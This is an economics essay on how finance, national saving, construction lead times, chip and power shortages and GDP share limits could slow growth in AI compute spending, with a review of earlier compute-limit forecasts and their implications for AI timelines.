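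Suppliers have taken on some of the risk. In one $63 billion deal, banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance a new company that buys Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and leases them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom must cover the difference between the equipment's sale price and 72.5% of the debt. If $60 billion of debt were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $23.5 billion and the lenders would lose $16.5 billion. Anthropic may also pay some of its rent to Broadcom in notes. These carry 9% interest, rising to 13% if Anthropic misses revenue targets, so its financing would become more expensive when it needed it most.

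A wave of defaults could stop even sound projects, because banks that lost a lot on bad data centres would have less to lend for good ones. AI investment could then fall well below what its value would justify. The largest American banks have almost $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers and the utilities that supply them, according to Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026).

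### Where the saving would come from

Even with willing lenders, a country can invest only what its people, companies and government save, plus what it borrows from abroad. Investment in the advanced economies is about 22% of GDP, according to Haver Analytics' *The Contest for Capital* (2026). Suppose AI investment in the United States rose from 1.8% of GDP to 8%. If total American investment is also close to 22% of GDP, taking the extra 6.2 points from other investment would mean building nearly a third fewer homes, factories and roads. Alternatively, households could consume about 9% less, or foreigners could lend about $2 trillion more a year, equal to a quarter of China's annual saving.

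Growth would make the choice easier. If GDP grew by 2% a year and the change took six years, AI investment would absorb just over half of the growth in output, and people could still consume slightly more each year. Imports also spread the burden, because a country that buys more foreign servers without exporting more has to borrow the difference abroad or sell assets.

The world saves roughly $30 trillion a year, based on China's savings of over $8 trillion, which are more than a quarter of the total. AI investment of about $1 trillion is a small part of world savings, but the $25 trillion that GATE's planner would invest at once is more than 80% of them. AI also has to compete for these savings with defence, electricity grids and government deficits. Companies in the advanced economies had been net savers for two decades, but in Germany and France they now invest more than they save.

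When more borrowers compete for the same saving, interest rates tend to rise. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, argued in February 2026 that AI would raise them this way, because businesses would want to invest more and people who expected higher incomes would save less. Kevin Warsh, then the nominee to chair the Fed, thought AI would hold down inflation and allow lower rates (Mena and Towfighi (2026), in *Trump’s Fed pick says AI could push down interest rates soon*). Both may be right about different periods, because companies have to build data centres before anyone becomes more productive by using them.

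Events so far fit Barr's view better. Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Sees Further Policy Adjustments As Inflation Risks Rise* (2026) reports that the Fed raised its main rate in September to a range of 3.75% to 4%, and that Barr named AI investment, tariffs and wars among the causes of inflation. In late November the American government was paying 4.82% to borrow for ten years, though how much of that is due to AI is unknown.

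Menzie Chinn's *The Sustainability of AI Investment amidst High Interest Rates* (Econbrowser, 2026) explains why the boom is now more sensitive to interest rates. Companies could largely ignore the rate increases of 2022 and 2023 when they were investing their own cash. Now they borrow, so each increase makes new projects more expensive, and their borrowing helps push rates up.

### How long it takes to build

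Epoch AI argued in 2025 that construction times would slow the growth of compute even if money were plentiful. Investors will rarely commit a trillion dollars before they know whether a hundred billion paid off, so they expand in steps and look at the returns from each. Bigger steps take longer to build, so their returns take longer to appear.

| What a developer needs | Its investment in compute | Lead time |
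|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to lead times. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and the stock was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030, but Epoch AI calculated that lead times would delay this to about 2035. Individual projects vary a lot. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, while Meta's Hyperion site was due to take four to five years.

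The predicted slowdown had not appeared by late 2026. The five hyperscalers' quarterly spending more than doubled in a year, and the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was still growing about 2.5-fold a year. One reason is that investors didn't wait for results. Anthropic and its suppliers signed contracts lasting up to 20 years while the returns were still very uncertain. Anthropic also grew by renting computing capacity that SpaceX already owned. Renting existing chips lets any single developer grow faster than new construction would allow, but it doesn't add to the world's supply.

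The lead times look about right. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Some of what it has reserved will become available only between 2028 and 2031, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026). Companies therefore decided in 2024 and 2025 on much of what they installed in 2026. Epoch AI's forecast could still come true in 2027 or 2028, when expansion depends more on chip factories that take years to build.

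### Chips, memory, power and neighbours

Shortages have moved around the supply chain. Alphabet and its rivals still face limits on advanced chips and electrical capacity, according to UA.News' *Alphabet reports negative free cash flow of $9.07 billion* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Stock Tumbles Alongside Qualcomm, Pushing Nasdaq to Its Worst Session* (2026) reports that Intel's data-centre revenue rose 78% in its latest quarter, but that Intel issued a weak forecast because of a shortage of memory chips.

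When factories can't expand quickly, extra money goes largely into higher prices. Suppose buyers have 50% more to spend but suppliers can deliver only 20% more chips. The price rises by 25%, and of every extra $50, $30 covers the price increase and $20 buys more chips. AllianceBernstein reports rising costs for AI processors, ordinary processors and memory. During a shortage, the share of GDP spent on compute therefore grows faster than the amount of compute. High prices also encourage suppliers to build factories, so this effect should weaken after two to five years.

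Electricity costs little compared with the chips that use it, but it can be hard to get quickly. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) puts the cost of gas-fired plants for a 7.4-gigawatt site at about $8 billion. Such a site would cost about $280 billion, based on Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt for data centres. Companies could pay several times the normal price for power without changing the total much, but they can't always buy a faster connection. Microsoft disclosed an $80 billion backlog of cloud orders that it couldn't fill for lack of power, according to Futurum Group's *AI Capex 2026*. In June 2026 the federal energy regulator ordered all six grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users.

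Local opposition may become the tightest limit on data-centre construction in the United States. The bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put about 30% of the data-centre capacity expected in 2028 at risk, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). Anthropic has promised to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centres need, which may help where residents object mainly to their electricity bills, but less where they object to water use or the buildings themselves.

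### If the government paid

Berg and Ho asked what the United States could achieve by the end of 2027 if it ran AI as a national project. They assumed a yearly budget of up to $244 billion, the same share of GDP as NASA received at its peak during the Apollo years. Apollo itself cost about half as much. The government would also pool private companies' chips, giving the project the equivalent of 27 million H100s. A 100-day training run on them could use about 2×10^29 operations, roughly 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's training run and about two years ahead of the trend.

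The five hyperscalers now spend almost as much as that budget in one quarter, though some of their data centres are abroad. The chips may also arrive a year sooner than Berg and Ho assumed. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the United States had 10.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025. If that stock grew as fast as chip sales, it would reach about 27 million by the end of 2026.

A government could still put the existing chips under one organisation's control. Berg and Ho estimate that this alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute and move progress forward by about a year. But those chips now serve paying customers and run several companies' research. A project that took them all would cut off much of the revenue that pays for the next generation of chips, and the government would have to replace that money.

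Wartime powers would help most with electricity and permits. The Defense Production Act lets the president put government orders ahead of others, so a project could get turbines and transformers first. Berg and Ho think the project could also use the act to requisition power from nearby plants. A government can also make people save through taxes and rationing, as the United States did in the Second World War. Without such measures, its borrowing would draw on the same pool of saving as everyone else's.

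Emergency powers would do much less for chip production. A factory ordered on the first day of a war would take four to five years to open, longer than the United States fought in the Second World War. Until then, more spending would mostly raise chip prices or divert chips from other buyers. A war over Taiwan, where TSMC makes most advanced AI chips, could leave the project with fewer chips than it would have had in peacetime. Berg and Ho also point out that developers need time for smaller test runs before a very large one, and a bigger budget would not remove that delay.

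### Telling the limits apart

Spending could also fall short because customers want less AI than companies expected. This would look like a financing problem at first, since lenders would withdraw in both cases. Prices can help distinguish the two.

| Sign | Finance is the limit | Construction is the limit | Demand is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of new chips and memory | Falls | Rises | Falls |
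| Rent for chips already running | Stays high | Stays high | Falls |
| AI companies' borrowing costs, relative to the government's | Rise | Change little | Rise |
| Reason for missing spending plans | Failed fundraising | Late deliveries | Cancelled orders |

In late 2026 construction still seemed to be the main limit for the strongest companies. Microsoft blamed late deliveries when it cut its spending forecast, and Anthropic was paying extra to get computing at short notice. Finance had become the limit for some weaker companies. After the sell-off, some lenders were reluctant to take on more AI debt and some borrowers shelved planned bond sales, according to iAfrica's *US Federal Reserve Names AI as Top Financial-Stability Risk*. OpenAI's flat revenue could be an early sign of weak demand, but it is one company, and much of the stall was reportedly due to a disappointing new model.

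The hyperscalers' next budgets, due in early 2027, will be their first since the November falls. If Amazon or Alphabet cut its plans while chip rents stayed high, finance would have become the limit even for companies that can borrow cheaply. If they raised their budgets again but spent less than planned because equipment arrived late, construction would still be the limit.

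## How long spending can keep driving compute growth

Many forecasts of advanced AI assume that compute will keep growing at its recent pace. That pace depended on spending growing many times faster than the economy. The share of GDP that can go into hardware is limited by how much AI is worth, how much lenders will lend and how much builders can build. Once spending reaches that limit, it can grow only as fast as GDP. Compute would still grow, but more slowly, and a system that needed far more compute than today's systems would arrive later than if the recent trend had continued.

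### The time to a ceiling

Each year's purchases of compute grow for two reasons. Companies spend more, and each dollar buys more:

growth in purchases = growth in spending × growth in compute per dollar

If spending rises by 50% and a dollar buys 30% more compute, buyers get 1.5 × 1.3 = 1.95 times as much compute as the year before.

Let s₀ be the compute share today and s_max the highest share the economy will support. If spending grows at rate g_I and GDP at rate g_Y, the share is (1 + g_I)/(1 + g_Y) times as large each year. It reaches the ceiling after T years, where

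T = ln(s_max/s₀) / ln((1 + g_I)/(1 + g_Y))

Wachter and Wachter expect the five American hyperscalers to spend the equivalent of 3.4% of US GDP in 2027. If their spending then grows by 50% a year and GDP by 5%, the share reaches 5% in about one year, 10% in three and 25% in five and a half. Once the share reaches a ceiling, spending can grow only as fast as GDP. If each dollar buys 1.3 times as much compute as the year before, compute purchases then grow by a factor of about 1.37 a year (1.05 × 1.3), down from 1.95 (1.5 × 1.3). Over five years, the faster rate multiplies purchases by 28 and the slower one by less than 5.

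Compute spending's share of GDP grows exponentially, so doubling the ceiling on that share delays the slowdown by less than two years. The highest share that fits the ordinary-technology view is 3.7% of GDP, while the explosive-growth view implies about 34%. At this pace, spending would reach the second level only about six years after the first.

### Newer figures for spending and prices

Most forecasts for 2027 imply spending growth of 45% to 65%, so 50% is still a reasonable figure, though hyperscaler spending has grown by about 70% a year since 2023. The starting share is more doubtful, because it is worldwide spending divided by American GDP. Goldman Sachs forecast in August that AI investment would be 1.3% of world GDP in 2027, and its later figure of $1.8 trillion would be about 1.5%. The table uses both starting points, with GDP growing by 5% a year.

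| Share in 2027 | Spending growth per year | Years to 5% | Years to 10% | Years to 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4% of US GDP | 20% | 2.9 | 8.1 | 14.9 |
| 3.4% of US GDP | 50% | 1.1 | 3.0 | 5.6 |
| 3.4% of US GDP | 70% | 0.8 | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| 1.5% of world GDP | 50% | 3.4 | 5.3 | 7.9 |
| 1.5% of world GDP | 70% | 2.5 | 3.9 | 5.8 |

Spending growth is more likely to slow gradually than to stay constant until spending hits the ceiling, which is what the formula assumes. A June 2026 commentary in Advisor Perspectives puts AI capex growth at 85% in 2024 and 76% in 2026, and forecasts that it will keep falling until 2030. If growth went from 50% to 35%, then 20%, then 5%, the share would rise from 3.4% to about 7% and stay there, even if the economy could have supported more. Slok reports a consensus that hyperscaler capex will stay at about 3% of US GDP from 2027 to 2029, which implies that the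 slowdown starts in 2028.

Epoch AI estimates that, after adjusting for inflation, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, with a likely range of 36% to 66%. Without that adjustment, the gain is 45%, which is the figure to use with spending in nominal dollars. Multiplying annual spending growth of 1.7 times by 1.45 gives compute growth of about 2.5 times a year, the same as Epoch AI's separate estimate from chip sales. Spending accounts for nearly three fifths of that growth in logarithmic terms. If spending reached a ceiling, compute purchases would grow by about 1.5 times a year.

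The 45% may not last. Performance per dollar hardly improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The data also end before the sharpest rises in memory prices. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that memory will take 47% of large cloud companies' capex in 2026 and 68% in 2027, when total capex will grow by 50%. On those figures, their other capex would fall by about 9% in 2027.

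That forecast looks too high. It implies a memory bill of roughly $940 billion, but TrendForce expects AI server sales, including the memory inside the servers, to total only about $920 billion that year, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). Ordinary servers and storage need memory too, but probably not enough to explain the difference. Still, rising prices are inflating budgets. International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* reports that Meta gave higher component prices as a reason for raising its 2026 spending forecast. Buyers have already reserved nearly all AI memory production for 2027 and 2028, according to Key4biz, so the shortage could last.

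The stock of working chips would grow more slowly too, but its growth would fall more gradually than that of purchases. If annual growth in purchases fell abruptly from 2.5-fold to 1.5-fold and no chips wore out, the stock would still grow 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.7-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third.

### How earlier forecasts of a limit have fared

The argument that spending will limit compute dates back at least to OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Training compute grew more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition system, and AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself to play Go.

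Two months later, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, estimated how long anyone could afford this growth. He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million and calculated that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. A private company willing to spend $20 billion on one experiment could keep up with the trend for about four years. The US government could keep up for five or six years by spending $200 billion, or 1% of GDP. Specialised chips that made computing a thousand times cheaper would add only three or four years. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had told a congressional hearing that he expected the trend to continue for another five years, which Carey called a bold prediction.

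Carey was right to doubt the trend, but it ended long before it reached his limits. OpenAI's GPT-3 used about 3,600 petaflop/s-days of compute in 2020, when the trend line was at 20,000. (A petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations a second for a day.) GPT-3 probably cost about $5 million to train. A forum post, *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, estimated that a model on the trend line when the post was written would have needed about 100 times as much compute as GPT-3 and cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion. Carey had presented his dates as upper bounds.

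In 2020 Ajeya Cotra used a spending limit to forecast when transformative AI would arrive. She estimated how much compute training such a system would take, partly by comparison with the human brain, then asked when someone could afford that much. She assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, that the cost would then double every two years, and that it would never exceed 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

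Cotra's figure for 2025 was about right or somewhat high, since the largest runs cost between $100 million and $1 billion in early 2026. Her growth rate now looks much too low, because Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. On her assumptions, spending on one run would reach the cap in the 2040s, but at the recent pace it would do so in five to seven years. The cap is untested, because even a billion-dollar run costs only about 0.003% of American GDP.

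In *AI and Compute*, a report for CSET, Lohn and Musser (2022) extended OpenAI's trend again. If the trend continued, one training run would cost more than US GDP by June 2026. If the price of computing halved every two years, this would be delayed only until May 2027. By the end of 2025, a single model would also need every AI chip in every data centre for three years. They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years, if it had not already.

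Lohn and Musser were right about the trend, but they wrongly expected future progress to rely much more on better algorithms than on larger amounts of compute. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, roughly 10,000-fold in total. They also thought that the difficulty of coordinating many chips might be the main obstacle to larger models. The biggest system they described used 4,480 chips, but xAI later built a cluster of more than 100,000 to train Grok 3.

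Epoch AI repeated Carey's calculation in 2022 with a slower trend, in which compute doubled every six months. It considered three scenarios, in which this trend could continue for about 8, 12 or 18 more years, and gave the shortest a weight of 75%. Compute has since grown slightly faster than this trend, and even the shortest scenario runs until 2030, so the forecast has held up so far.

Carey, and separately Lohn and Musser, correctly showed that the growth rate they examined could not last. Developers then moved to a slower rate that they could afford for much longer. The 50% growth rate in the table could slow in the same way, so three years to reach 10% of US GDP is better read as an early date for the slowdown than as a central forecast.

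### Progress after spending levels off

A few developers could increase their compute faster than the industry for a while by using a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and their compute grew fourfold a year while the world total tripled, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. After that, fourfold growth would require the whole industry's capex to more than double every year. Capex that started at 3.4% of US GDP would pass 20% in two years.

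Developers can also put more of their own compute into training. OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 accounted for about 7% of its spending on compute. Raising that share to half would allow a run about seven times as large. If the company's total compute grew 1.5-fold a year, the larger share would keep training compute growing fivefold a year for about another year and a half. Epoch AI expects such a shift to extend that growth by one or two years. But the developer would have less compute left for experiments and paying customers, so it might find fewer new methods and earn less to spend on the next model.

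Better algorithms could make up for more of the slowdown. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Part of this comes from cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. According to a forum essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the paper attributes about a threefold gain each year to better algorithms, which is close to two other published estimates. A threefold yearly gain is much faster than the 25-fold gain over six years that Lohn and Musser reported for image recognition.

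Better algorithms can compensate for slower compute growth only if algorithmic progress doesn't depend on that growth. Suppose algorithms improve threefold a year and compute growth drops from 2.5 times to 1.5 times a year. If algorithms keep improving at the same rate, overall progress slows by about a quarter, measured as growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. If researchers need ever more compute to find better algorithms, overall progress slows by more than half. AI systems that do research may weaken this dependence, but they also need chips for experiments.

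Faster economic growth would also raise the amount that a fixed share of GDP can buy. If GDP grew by 30% a year, purchases of compute at the ceiling would grow about 1.9-fold a year, using the 45% figure for hardware. To keep them growing 2.5-fold a year, GDP would have to grow by about 70% a year. Growth this fast would require AI that had already transformed the economy, so it could sustain a compute boom only if the money for the boom lasted until then.

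### Turning slower compute into later dates

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how much a slowdown would delay AI. They measure ability by METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and algorithms improve as developers run more experiments. In the long run,

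growth in time horizon = γ × (1 + r) × growth in compute

where γ is the percentage rise in the time horizon from 1% more training compute, and r is the return to research, with experiments as the only input. If compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon.

A test of whether γ is constant compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Bigger models had longer time horizons, roughly as a constant γ predicts, but the gains levelled off somewhat among the largest. After adjusting for how efficiently developers had balanced model size and training data, the relationship explained about 95% of the variation within each family and benchmark. Two families are a small sample, and if γ falls with scale, the delays would be longer.

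In OpenAI's own spending projections, growth in compute slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, the model predicts that systems that complete one-month tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. Systems that complete them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than on the old trend. The second delay is longer because more of the progress has to happen after the slowdown.

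If a milestone was due D years after the slowdown begins, and progress then continues at a fraction ρ of its old rate, the milestone comes D × (1/ρ − 1) years late. For example, a milestone due five years after compute growth falls from 2.5-fold to 1.5-fold a year would be a little over six years late if algorithmic progress slowed in the same proportion, but only about 1.7 years late if algorithms kept improving threefold a year.

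The dates for one-month tasks are already outdated because they assume that the time horizon doubles every seven months. METR reported in November 2026 that it was doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models could manage tasks of up to 27 hours. At that pace, AI would reach a 50% success rate on one-month tasks (about 167 working hours) before the end of 2027, so a slowdown in 2028 would not delay it.

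The faster pace is also evidence against the model, because compute has not sped up similarly. METR attributed most of the speed-up it found at Anthropic to AI's help with research. Whitfill and colleagues exclude this effect by assuming that research labour never limits algorithmic progress. The delays they project are therefore probably too long if AI keeps speeding up research, but they are still a good estimate of what would happen if experiments became the bottleneck.

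### When a breakthrough is most likely

Nobody knows how much compute it would take to train AI that could do most human work. Suppose each tenfold increase has a 10% chance of being enough. The chance of developing such AI in a given year then depends on the factor by which developers increase training compute that year.

If compute grows fivefold a year, it increases by about 0.7 of an order of magnitude annually, so the chance is about 7% a year. At 1.5-fold growth, it increases by less than a fifth of an order of magnitude, and the chance falls to a little under 2%. Five years at the faster rate give a total chance of about 30%, which would take about 20 years to reach at the slower rate. If algorithms also kept improving threefold a year, the annual chance would fall proportionally less, from about 12% to 7%.

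On these assumptions, a breakthrough is most likely before spending levels off, probably between now and the early 2030s. If none came by then, forecasters should expect a longer wait than they did before, even though AI would have improved. This is less true of a breakthrough that depends on a new idea rather than a bigger training run, because researchers could make such a discovery in any year and would have more chips for experiments after the slowdown than before it.
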